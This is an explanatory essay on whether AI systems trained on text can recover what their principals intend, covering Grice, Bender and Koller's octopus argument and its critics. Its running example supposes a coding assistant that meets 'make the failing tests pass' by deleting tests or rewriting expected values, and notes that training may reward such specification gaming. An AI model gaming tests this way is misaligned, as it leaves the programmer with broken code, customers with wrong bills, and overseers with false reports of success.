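# Whether a system trained only on text can recover what its principal intends

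## What it means to recover an intention from text

People direct AI systems largely by writing to them. A user types a request, or an engineer writes a rule for scoring the system's behaviour. The system's principal is the person or body it acts for and whose instructions it is to follow. Written instructions leave out most of what their authors take for granted, so the system has to work out what the principal wanted. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether a system trained only on text could do this.

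These systems are mostly large language models, which learn by predicting the next word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the procedure. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adjusts that vector based on the surrounding text, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly changes the model's parameters to make that token more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model learns anything about the people who wrote its training text, it does so because that helped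 it predict their next word.

### One instruction, taken apart

Suppose a programmer maintains billing software with the help of a coding assistant built on such a model. The software has tests, which are small programs that run part of it and compare the result with an expected value. Some tests fail, and the programmer writes "make the failing tests pass". This could mean "repair the program" or "get the test run to report success by any means, including deleting tests".

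The *form* of the instruction is its observable part, here a string of 27 characters. Its *standing meaning* is what the expression means in every context of use, by the conventions of English. In this case, it is roughly that the addressee should make certain tests pass that now fail. This leaves open which tests and, more importantly, how to make them pass. Deleting the tests arguably would not follow the instruction, since a deleted test neither passes nor fails. But the assistant could change the expected value in each test to whatever the broken program produces. It would then have followed the instruction literally, and customers would still get wrong bills.

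*Communicative intent* is what a speaker means to convey or get done by an utterance on one occasion. It can change while the utterance's form and standing meaning stay the same. The programmer usually means that the assistant should repair the program. But if she has just removed a discount scheme from the software, and the failing tests checked that scheme, she may well mean that the assistant should remove those tests.

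The *underlying goal* is the outcome the principal wrote the instruction to achieve, in this case correct bills. Doing what she intends usually serves that goal, but not always. Suppose one test contains an out-of-date tax rate and the programmer hasn't noticed. She intends the assistant to work on the program until that test passes, but if the assistant does so, the bills will be wrong.

Writing the task as a formula does not remove these gaps. An engineer training the assistant might use a reward function that gives one point if the test run reports no failures and zero otherwise. The formula and the English sentence are both specifications, or explicit statements of the task. The formula's standing meaning is much more precise than the sentence's, but the assistant can still earn the point by deleting every test.

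### Grice on what a speaker means

The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. He held that the speaker's meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates his analysis with a driver at night who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car whose lights are off. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Grice wanted the last condition because of cases like Herod's. Herod showed Salome the severed head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John was dead and to recognise that intention. He did not *mean* by this that John was dead, because the head was reason enough for her to believe it.

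Grice wrote requests as !(*p*), where *p* is the state of affairs the speaker wants. In his 1968 version, a speaker means !(*p*) if she intends her hearer to think that she intends *p* to come about, and also intends him to intend *p* himself, partly because she does. In the programmer's case, *p* might be "the program is repaired so that the tests succeed" or "the run reports success". Her intention determines which, since the English words leave it open. So on Grice's account, a hearer who knows English well but has not identified *p* has not yet understood the request.

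Philosophers have argued over the details ever since. Stephen Schiffer dropped the requirement that recognition of the intention serve as a reason for the listener's response. If Rachel asks Roger for an acquaintance's name and he answers "Rose", he has told her something even if the word simply jogs her memory. But Schiffer's replacement still defines speaker meaning by the speaker's intentions, so a listener has to find out much the same thing.

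Philosophers disagree about how listeners work out what a speaker means. In Grice's best-known example, a driver mentions being low on gas and is told that there is a station around the corner. The driver concludes that the station is open, although the sentence does not entail it. One sign of this is that the speaker can add "but I don't know whether it is open" without contradiction. Similarly, a programmer who says "Make the failing tests pass" may mean that she wants a real repair, but her words don't entail this, since she could coherently add "and I don't care how." Grice held that hearers infer the speaker's intent from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker had a reason to speak, a process called pragmatic inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Lepore and Stone have argued that linguistic rules govern most or perhaps all of what Grice explained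 in this way, while Recanati gives pragmatic reasoning a larger role than most people recognise. If Lepore and Stone are right, more of the speaker's meaning follows from shared conventions, which presumably leave regular traces in text, so a text-trained learner has less to infer.

Listeners rely on more than words to work out what a speaker means. The chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* describes speakers as expecting a package of linguistic and extralinguistic information to make them understood, and hearers as relying on the same package. Context here means everything besides the utterance that bears on what the speaker means, written or unwritten. An assistant can read a note in the project's files that the discount scheme has gone, but it has no access to a lunch conversation about the scheme unless somebody writes it down.

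### Meaning something and working out what someone meant

Whether a language model means anything by its own output is a different question from whether it can work out what somebody else meant, though people often confuse the two. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) addresses the first question. It argues that expressions have meanings on an occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing.

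The case for the first premise is quite persuasive. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. Her intention therefore determines what she said, even though everyone around her naturally understood it differently.

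The second premise rests on how models work. They learn to predict tokens, the tokeniser splits text by frequency instead of by units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector for the animal and for the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. But the point about vectors holds only for the vector a model starts from. Keller and Eisenmann, also using "bat" as an example, explain that if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text, later processing may remove the animal features from the word's vector. A model can therefore distinguish the two meanings internally, though whether that amounts to an intention is a separate question.

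Others attack the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words a model is trained on already have a history of meaningful use, and that this history is enough to give the model's words their reference. A person whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence from a web page still refers to Peano when she repeats it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name's reference requires an intention to borrow it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's original reference.

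We can ask whether the coding assistant can understand the programmer without settling this dispute. Her intentions determine what she meant, and the assistant's task is to work that out. We can test it by checking whether its conclusion changes when her meaning does. It should conclude that she wants a repair on an ordinary day and a deletion on the day the discount scheme ends. If the assistant repairs the program, the program works even if the message reporting the repair strictly speaking means nothing. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from model outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them.

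They discuss the listener's side only briefly, writing that a model trained purely on text has no information about the things words refer to, and so cannot interpret other people's communicative intentions. For this they cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. That claim needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from anything about who can *mean* something by a sentence. If anything, the story of Sita and the bat makes the listener's task look harder, since a listener could know what every English word can mean and still not know which bat she had in mind.

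### What "trained only on text" covers

Strictly, a text-only system is trained only on strings of text, with no images, actions, ratings or other signals attached. Everyday usage is looser. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" sometimes for language-only systems and sometimes for models that also process images, code and tool commands, and notes the difference where it matters. There are four kinds of training signal to distinguish.

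A model is first trained on raw text, such as web pages, reference works, program code and programmers' discussions of it. From this text it can learn what people tend to write before and after an instruction like "make the failing tests pass". Developers then often fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. These examples are also text, but somebody has chosen them to show what a good response looks like.

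Developers use human ratings in post-training, the stage after next-word prediction. Raters label the model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developer wants, and the developer trains the model to produce more outputs like those the raters preferred. A rater who marks down a response that deleted the tests provides evidence about what people want from such instructions, even if nobody ever wrote it down. A model trained on ratings is therefore no longer text-only, even if every prompt and answer is text.

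When training uses executed code or tasks, a computer carries out the model's actions and returns a score. This gives the model contact with something outside text, since a program either runs or crashes. But the score can be misleading evidence of intention. If it records only whether the test run reported success, fixing the code and deleting the failing test earn the same score. Training may then reinforce specification gaming, which means scoring well on a specification by doing something its author did not intend.

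Images connect words with how things look, which may help a model know what a bat is but hardly helps it work out what the programmer meant about her tests.

The leading models of 2026 are trained on much more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions. The model's system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies its release, mentions grading during reinforcement learning, which is training by scores. OpenAI is less specific about the human contribution, though its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 lists data from users and human trainers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same size bands for text and images as OpenAI's summary,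 but no audio or video. It also lists human or other preference judgements used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds that crowd workers select preferred responses, and its review of training data covers computer-use tasks and other reinforcement-learning environments. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models produce only text, so it is easy to assume wrongly that they learned only from text.

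Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, vary more. In *EU AI Act*, a comparison of developers' disclosures, Maynard classes Microsoft's older Phi-4 as text-only, meaning that it was trained without images, audio or video, but the label does not show whether ratings were used. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Maynard cites a technical report that describes about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports 17 trillion text tokens for Apertus 1.5, from public text-only datasets derived mainly from web documents, and publishes the model both with and without instruction tuning. A version without post-training is the closest most researchers can get to a text-only system, provided that it was not trained on images either.

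These disclosures give little detail. The public summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which European Union law requires, consist largely of size bands and ticked boxes, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project gives them a D+ for usefulness on a scale from A+ to F. Nobody outside the companies can tell from them how much of a model's grasp of instructions came from text and how much from ratings or tasks. So if a current assistant reads the programmer correctly, that is good evidence that its whole training was enough, but much weaker evidence that text alone would have been.

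### Three questions

"Can a text-only system recover what its principal intends?" contains three questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Is the information there? The text available to the system, in training and at the moment of the request, may or may not contain enough to tell the programmer who wants a repair from the one who wants the tests gone. If two principals with different intentions would have produced exactly the same text, no learner can do better than a guess about which is more common.

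2. Can a learner extract it? Information can be present in text and still be out of reach for a given method of training, a given amount of data or a given size of model. Next-word prediction favours whatever improves prediction, and it is an empirical matter how far that includes the intentions behind instructions.

3. Does the system act on it? An assistant might represent quite accurately that the programmer wants the program repaired and delete the tests anyway, because its training rewarded successful test runs.

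## The argument that form alone cannot supply intent

By 2020, researchers and journalists often wrote that language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 "understood" language. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) objected in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Most later work on the question starts from their paper. They define meaning in terms of communicative intent, so if they are right, a text-only coding assistant cannot learn what the programmer means by "make the failing tests pass", however much text it is trained on.

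### Definitions and premises

Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, which contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) such that speakers can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand is to retrieve *i* given *e*. A second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, pairs expressions with their standing meanings, which form the set *S*. Each language, such as English or Japanese, has its own *C*. Bender and Koller leave open what standing meanings are like, requiring only that each has an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

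A speaker with intent *i* picks an expression whose standing meaning *s* suits *i* in the situation. The listener reconstructs *s*, then uses what he knows about the situation and the speaker's state of mind to work out *i*. If a photographer asks him to "do a Napoleon", knowing English gives him only part of what she means, and he has to work out that she wants his hand inside his coat.

*M* can pair one expression (*e*) with many intents (*i*). For example, it pairs "make the failing tests pass" with both wanting the code fixed and wanting the tests removed. A system could therefore know all of *M* and still not know which of these the programmer intended. Slides by Bender (2024) account for this by defining understanding as recovering *i* from *e* "in a context". The 2020 argument addresses the earlier question of whether a text-only system could acquire *M* at all.

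Bender and Koller do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To understand a language, a learner must be able to get from expressions to communicative intents, so it must learn *M*. People do this by way of *C*.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language, and standing meanings need interpretations that connect them to things outside language.
3. The training data of a text-only system contain expressions and no independent sign of what their authors intended or were talking about.
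4. A learner cannot learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
5. So a text-only system learns neither *M* nor *C*.
6. People constantly form new intents, and a system without *M* could keep up only by memorising infinitely many replies. Sooner or later, its use of language will diverge from that of someone who understands.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who knows no English and cannot visit the islands, taps the cable. He is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

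At first A sends small talk about her day. Bender and Koller think O could probably carry on this conversation, because such messages mainly serve a social purpose and the replies only have to be coherent. In their view, fluent small talk doesn't show that O has learned what the words mean.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he cannot try it out. But he has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often replied to messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends the same reply. A may well accept it, but only because she assumes that B wrote it and supplies a suitable intent herself. Bender and Koller use this stage to show that a listener's satisfaction is poor evidence about the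 speaker.

Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A stock phrase wouldn't help her, because a good answer depends on what sticks and bears are like. The bear eats A before she notices the deception, but Bender and Koller write that O would otherwise have failed the test at this point.

Bender and Koller acknowledge that the bear stage requires reasoning and creative thinking as well as *M*, and many people who know what "bear" and "stick" mean would have nothing useful to suggest. They therefore add two narrower cases that don't require such reasoning or creativity.

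Bender and Koller describe two tests. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The meaning of a Java program here is the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when it runs. The tester gives the model a program and asks for its output. In the second, the model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The tester then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping, or tells it that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!" and asks it to pick out the part of the picture that is cute. Bender and Koller readily call these tests ridiculous, and their point is that the tests are unfair because of what the training data lack.

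Neither case has much to do with intent. A billing program that produces wrong bills has a definite meaning in the sense used in the Java example, but that meaning isn't what the programmer intended. The photographs test whether a model can connect "dog" with dogs. If a model failed both tests, we would learn that its training had not connected its symbols to program runs or to pictures. We would still need the general premises to draw a conclusion about what speakers intend.

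### Learning about what the data do not show

An obvious objection is that if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, a system that sees only language lacks it by definition. Bender and Koller answer that they made the definition as general as they could, and that a definition without the link would ignore a core function of language, which is to convey intents. This seems fair, and the word "meaning" hardly matters here, since the question is about intents. The definition also doesn't entail that such a system can't recover intents. It puts intents outside the training data, but learners often find out about things outside their data, so the argument needs the further claim that they can't do so here. Bender made this claim to TIME magazine, saying that to expect a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic".

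In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) argues against this claim by pointing to latent variables, which a learner never observes but can infer from their effects. A hidden Markov model, for example, describes a process that moves between unseen states, each of which produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. From the symbols alone, a learner may be able to recover how the process moves between states and what each state tends to produce. It won't know what people call the states, but a short table could match each state to its name. One could measure how much the learner knew before it saw the table by comparing the number of bits in the table with the number in the learned model. Michael adds that the learner has a large advantage in this example because it knows from the start that it is looking for a hidden Markov model.

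Michael also has a version with the octopus. Suppose O has worked out from the cable where every colour word lies on a scale from "light" to "dark", another from "warm" to "cool", and so on, without knowing what any of these words refers to. O then climbs ashore, and A shows him what the ends of each scale look like. He can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

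Bender accepted something close to this in an online discussion that Michael quotes. She wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle get a long way. Stevan Harnad's *Vector Grounding?* makes a similar point about words in general, that people need to connect only some of them directly to things and can ground the rest through language. Harnad insists that the direct connections have to exist, so this doesn't help a system that has none. But it does weaken the thesis from the claim that a text-only system learns no meaning to the claim that it lacks some part of meaning, which Michael thinks could be quite small.

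The gap between form and intent may be smaller for a coding assistant than for the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. They allow that intents can be about abstract worlds, such as computer file systems. When a programmer wants a function repaired, she wants a piece of text changed, and the assistant changes it by writing text. It does not have to recognise a physical object such as a coconut. This does not extend to any bills or customers the code concerns, which are outside the files.

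### What ordinary text contains

The thought experiments assume a corpus with no signal of communicative intent, but in ordinary text people often discuss what they and others meant. Suppose someone in an online thread asks for some tests to be made to pass, someone else replies that they deleted the tests, and the first person answers angrily. Learning that people who make such requests usually want the code repaired could help a model predict the angry answer.

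Bender and Koller could reply that a description of an intent is just more form. If the learner can't interpret the request, it can't interpret the complaint either. They cite Harnad's example of someone who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the model can just interpret the description, but a learner inferring a latent variable doesn't have to interpret it. If people who want repairs and people who want deletions tend to write different things before and after the request, the text carries a signal of intent that the learner can use to predict what comes next.

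Colleagues told Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests. But they say that its developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret them, and that it would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

Michael replies that no special equipment is necessary, because ordinary next-token prediction can require a model to work out what code does. A Java test often begins `assertEquals(f(x),` and continues with the expected value. To predict that value, a model usually has to work out what *f* returns for *x*. Code also contains weaker clues. For example, a number used to pick an item from a list almost always lies within the list's length. Michael seems right, and this is a problem for the original claim. Unit tests are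 text, like the rest of the code. If they count as grounding, then the text on GitHub contains some grounding, and a model trained on that text was never trained "only on form" in the sense the argument needs.

Labelled tasks are a further exception. Reading-comprehension datasets pair texts with questions and correct answers, and other datasets mark whether one sentence follows from another. Such labels specify relations of meaning, and Bender and Koller write that "our arguments do not apply to such scenarios". They are less sure about "tl;dr", which internet users write before a short summary and which researchers had used to make GPT-2 summarise. The model might be finding summaries without understanding the text, or using the cue might add a signal beyond pure form. They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from dialogue data that record whether the exchange succeeded.

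By the same reasoning, the argument does not cover training on human ratings. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) makes this point about GPT-3.5, whose training on human feedback arguably gave it information about communicative intent. The leading assistants of 2026 have all had such training, so the argument strictly applies only to models without post-training.

Text may still be an incomplete or biased record of what people intend. Michael discusses reporting bias, in which people write about black sheep disproportionately often because ordinary sheep aren't worth mentioning. Intentions are probably subject to the same bias. Programmers complain when someone deletes a test, but few write down that they want their customers to get correct bills. Michael also worries about whether a model can identify causes. Programmers choose which cases to test, and a model may be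 unable to separate their habits of choice from the rules of Java. Similarly, a model might learn what usually follows a request without learning how the speaker's purpose explains it. It might then go wrong when circumstances change, such as when the discount scheme ends.

### Two islands and the whole internet

O's trouble with the bear could come from the kind of data he has or from having too little of it. Bender and Koller say that quantity isn't the problem, since O can listen for as long as he likes. But a longer recording of the same two people isn't necessarily more varied. B knows about bears from his life before the island, and presumably from books. If bears never came up on the cable, O lacks a good deal of *text* that B has read, and we can infer little from his failure about what he could have learned from a wider range of text.

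Bender and Koller would say that a library only postpones the problem, because the bear stands for anything new. Michael reads them this way, and points out that repeating a national park's advice about bears has little to do with B's ability to handle a new situation and anticipate what A needs. This reading makes the test fairer but much harder to apply, because it is difficult to say which requests are new when the corpus has trillions of tokens.

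Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to an astronomer. Astronomers watched lights in the sky that they could not influence, and eventually worked out what was going on. Kepler relied largely on observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected. O might likewise consider every theory of what is happening above the water and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. He could start from the tides, which he and the islanders both experience. Guerzhoy admits that this is a kind of cheating, since O then has more than the messages, and asks whether numbers such as π could serve the same purpose without cheating.

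The astronomy comparison shows that passive observation can lead to knowledge of hidden causes, but not that it will. Guerzhoy also notes that the best Earth-centred models, with their many added circles, at first predicted the data better than Copernicus's did. The astronomer reaches the right theory by preferring simple ones, and whether a language model's training gives it the right preference is an empirical question. A defender of Bender and Koller might add that this preference is information that doesn't come from the text. Michael more or less accepts this, but replies that every learning system has some such bias, so having one is hardly a special advantage.

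Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Infants in an English-speaking environment can learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds by playing briefly with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn a new word when the speaker is attending to the same thing as they are, but not when the speaker is behind a screen. These results are good evidence that children need interaction. But television has pictures as well as speech, so the Dutch children had much more than form and still failed. Applied to machines, this result would count equally against models trained on video, so we learn rather little from it about text in particular.

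### New intents and finite memories

Bender and Koller think that if O had not learned any meaning, he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep giving sensible answers, because people always have new things to say. This assumes that a system either understands or looks up stored answers, but a system can also learn a rule from a limited number of cases and apply it to others.

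Bender and Koller use arithmetic as a simple example. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got back seven, six, ten, five and, in one case, no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict strings. GPT-3 was also a pure language model when it was released in 2020, and Michael reports that it answered the paper's arithmetic questions correctly when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried them. Guerzhoy cites later work in which small networks learned to add integers, and concludes that Bender and Koller had overlooked how a learner's biases can help it model what the data describe.

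The prediction that a system trained only on form could not learn arithmetic was wrong. Written sums are form and don't contain the numbers they refer to, yet a system trained on them learned to get new ones right. A defender of the argument can reply that numbers are a special case because their structure is so regular. Human purposes are certainly messier. But then the difference between learning arithmetic and recovering intent is one of degree, and the difficulty no longer follows simply from the absence of meanings in the data.

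Bender and Koller are less absolute about what models learn than their headline suggests. They grant that BERT "has probably learned something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it, and that a network's internal representations capture which words are similar. But they deny that these representations are communicative intents, arguing that the representations are not enough to build a coconut catapult.

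### Unsupervised translation

Bender and Koller write that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if translation systems trained without human translations became as accurate as ordinary ones. Most translation software learns from pairs of sentences that people have translated, but in 2018 Lample and colleagues built systems that used only separate collections of text in each language. A system of this kind starts from a rough match between the two vocabularies. It then translates a French sentence into English and trains on turning its own English back into the original French. Bender and Koller immediately add that this result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

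Large language models have since made the test harder to run without confounds. Many web pages exist in several languages, and some show a text beside its translation. A model trained on the web may therefore translate well partly because it has read translations, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about what a model can learn from separate collections of text.

If a system that had seen no translations became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, Bender and Koller could still adopt their alternative reading, that translation doesn't require understanding. But that would leave fewer tasks that could reveal a failure to understand. The result would also bear more on standing meaning than on intent. A French version of "make the failing tests pass" can be just as ambiguous as the English one, so a translator can translate it perfectly without finding out what the programmer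 wants.

### From GPT-2's bear to the present

Bender and Koller also tested their bear example on GPT-2. When the prompt was a

 plea for help from someone facing a bear with only sticks, GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then made the prompt more explicit by having a survivalist begin to give advice. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over the victim's head so that her heart would stop and she would feel no fear. Bender and Koller attributed these responses to GPT-2 not knowing what the words mean.

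Michael has a different explanation. GPT-2 learned to continue web text, and a web page that begins with a man shouting about a bear may well turn out to be a joke. O was trained on exactly the task he is tested on, predicting B's replies. A model whose continuations are bad advice might still have the knowledge that good advice requires. Michael reports that Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3 after some effort on the prompt. That effort is significant, because a person in B's place wouldn't need coaxing to see that A wants help.

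A leading assistant of 2026 needs none either. It recognizes the plea as a request for help and gives sensible, practical advice. The change is due partly to scale and partly to post-training. Lupyan (2025) observes in *Large language models have learned to use language* that models without post-training make "lousy conversationalists" despite their enormous knowledge of language and the world, and that the public took little interest in GPT-3 until OpenAI released a fine-tuned version as ChatGPT.

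This refutes any argument from GPT-2's answers to the limits of language models in general. It also makes it hard to believe that a machine in O's position would have to fall back on "Cool idea, great job!" It doesn't refute the thesis that form alone is insufficient, because today's assistants have had much more than form. Good advice about bears also proves little about new situations, because so much has been written about bears.

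It is unclear whether any behaviour could refute the thesis. Bender and Koller say that a form-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they don't specify one. Lupyan cites work in which language models passed the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation, and argues that use is what counts. Bender and Koller can always reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Michael recalls asking, or hearing someone ask, a similar question about the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns meant to require common sense. Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose it, replied that if a statistical system passed, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." Systems later scored over 90% while doing badly on other tests of understanding, so Morgenstern's caution was reasonable. But Michael warns that someone who always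 answers this way has stopped responding to evidence.

Checking whether a model answers consistently when a question is reworded is a better test than a single impressive reply. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a question, had the model itself translate or paraphrase it, and checked whether the new version got the same answer. Often it didn't, even for simple facts. They used a June 2023 version of the model, so the result can't be applied to present models, but the method is useful. In the programmer's case, we could reword her instruction without changing her intent and check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusion.

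### Bender and Koller in 2026

In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture given in February, Bender (2026) repeats the argument that an octopus with access only to form learns only patterns in form. One slide, titled "The meaning is not in the text", shows a Japanese sentence saying that, according to the teacher, girls like Pokémon more than boys do. Someone who knows Japanese can get from the characters to the standing meaning, but this is only the first step towards what the speaker meant. In another example, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take it, and B answers, "I didn't say that."

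These examples show that a reader has to bring knowledge to a text, which hardly anybody disputes. Bender needs to show that a system couldn't have got that knowledge from *other* text, and the umbrella example doesn't show this. Bender also notes that readers form a picture of an author's mind even though they can't check their interpretation with the author. So a person can often recover an intention from the words on the page and what they already know.

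Bender goes further elsewhere, writing with Inie in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that such systems do not actually answer people's questions. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Bender is right if this means that nothing in the training guarantees a true answer, but taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with models that reliably get new sums right.

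Other researchers have not agreed on an answer. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) compares five positions from the literature and rejects them all in favor of a sixth. He argues that both plain language models and chatbots trained on feedback have two kinds of meaning, one from how expressions relate to each other and one from what they refer to.

Koller's view is now more qualified than the 2020 paper's claim that a system trained only on form could not learn meaning at all. In the abstract for *LLMs for language and reasoning*, a summer-term lecture, Koller (2026) writes that it is hard not to be impressed by the text and code these models produce, and that they seem to encode unprecedented amounts of knowledge, though faulty and inconsistent. Koller then promises to argue that the way they are trained "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding".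 But a system could fall well short of human-level understanding and still work out, most of the time, that a programmer who asks for passing tests wants her program repaired.

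## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

An instruction is about particular things. When the programmer writes "make the failing tests pass", she is talking about certain tests, and indirectly about bills and the customers who pay them. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it picks out *reference*. If a system trained on text cannot tell what words refer to, it is hard to see how it could work out what she wants.

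Much of the philosophical literature asks whether the words a system produces refer to anything. A listener needs a different ability, which is to tell what somebody else is referring to.

### Reference inherited from earlier speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine ants whose path through sand happens to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. But Luke, a student whose only information about Peano is that sentence, says something false about Peano when he texts it to a friend, because Gödel proved this. They argue that Luke's words refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano.

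This idea comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts.

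If reference works like this, a model's "Peano" might refer to Peano just as Luke's does, because the people who wrote its training data used words that already had a history. Koch defends a similar view of names and kind terms. For this to work, the model would have to count as part of the speech community, and perhaps have at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it can.

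Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, but wherever H₂O appears in the word's history, oxygen appears too, so the history doesn't single out either one. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because chemists also ask for water when they want a drink, and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on the experiment. Ostertag invokes Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to borrow a name's reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions, or if reference turned out not to need them, but doubts that either is true.

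The oxygen example is a good objection to relying on history alone. A defender could answer that a word's history narrows down the candidates and that the way people use the word determines which one it refers to. People write that fish swim in water and that fires need oxygen, and a model can learn such differences from text. But a defender who gives this answer gives up the idea that a word's history is enough.

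Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for names and kind terms. They also give a reason to want it to be true. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, we couldn't say the biography got anything wrong about him. But these words are a small part of a language. Nobody can trace "democracy" back to an object that someone once named, and what "here" and "us" pick out depends on who is speaking and where. Baggio and Murphy also hold that, strictly speaking, people rather than words refer to things.

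The history of a word may not be enough to determine what an instruction refers to. "The failing tests" may refer to different tests on Monday and on Friday, though the history of the word "test" is the same on both days.

Luke's example also shows how little inherited reference helps a listener identify what a word refers to. If someone gave him a list of logicians described only by their work and asked him to point to Peano, he would choose Gödel. He would do better with a library catalogue, where he could look up the name without knowing anything about the man. So a model's words could refer to the right things while the model misidentified what its principal was talking about, unless it could consult something like the catalogue.

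### Meaning from relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), give reference a smaller role. As Søgaard describes their position, models learn the part of meaning that relates expressions to each other, but not the part that connects them to things. For example, someone who knows what "car" means knows that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle, and text can teach this. Piantadosi and Hill add that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent. Instructions often contain such words, like "deadline" and "compatible", and it is hard to say what one would point at to explain them.

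Søgaard thinks it would be odd to deny that models learn such relations, given how well they identify what follows from a sentence or which words are synonyms. He suspects that even people who say models have only syntax would accept this if pressed.

The coding assistant could learn a lot from relations of this kind, including that a deleted test neither passes nor fails, that people repair programs because they want them to work, and that a wrong bill leads to a complaint. It could learn these facts without having seen a bill, and it needs all of them to distinguish the two readings of the programmer's request.

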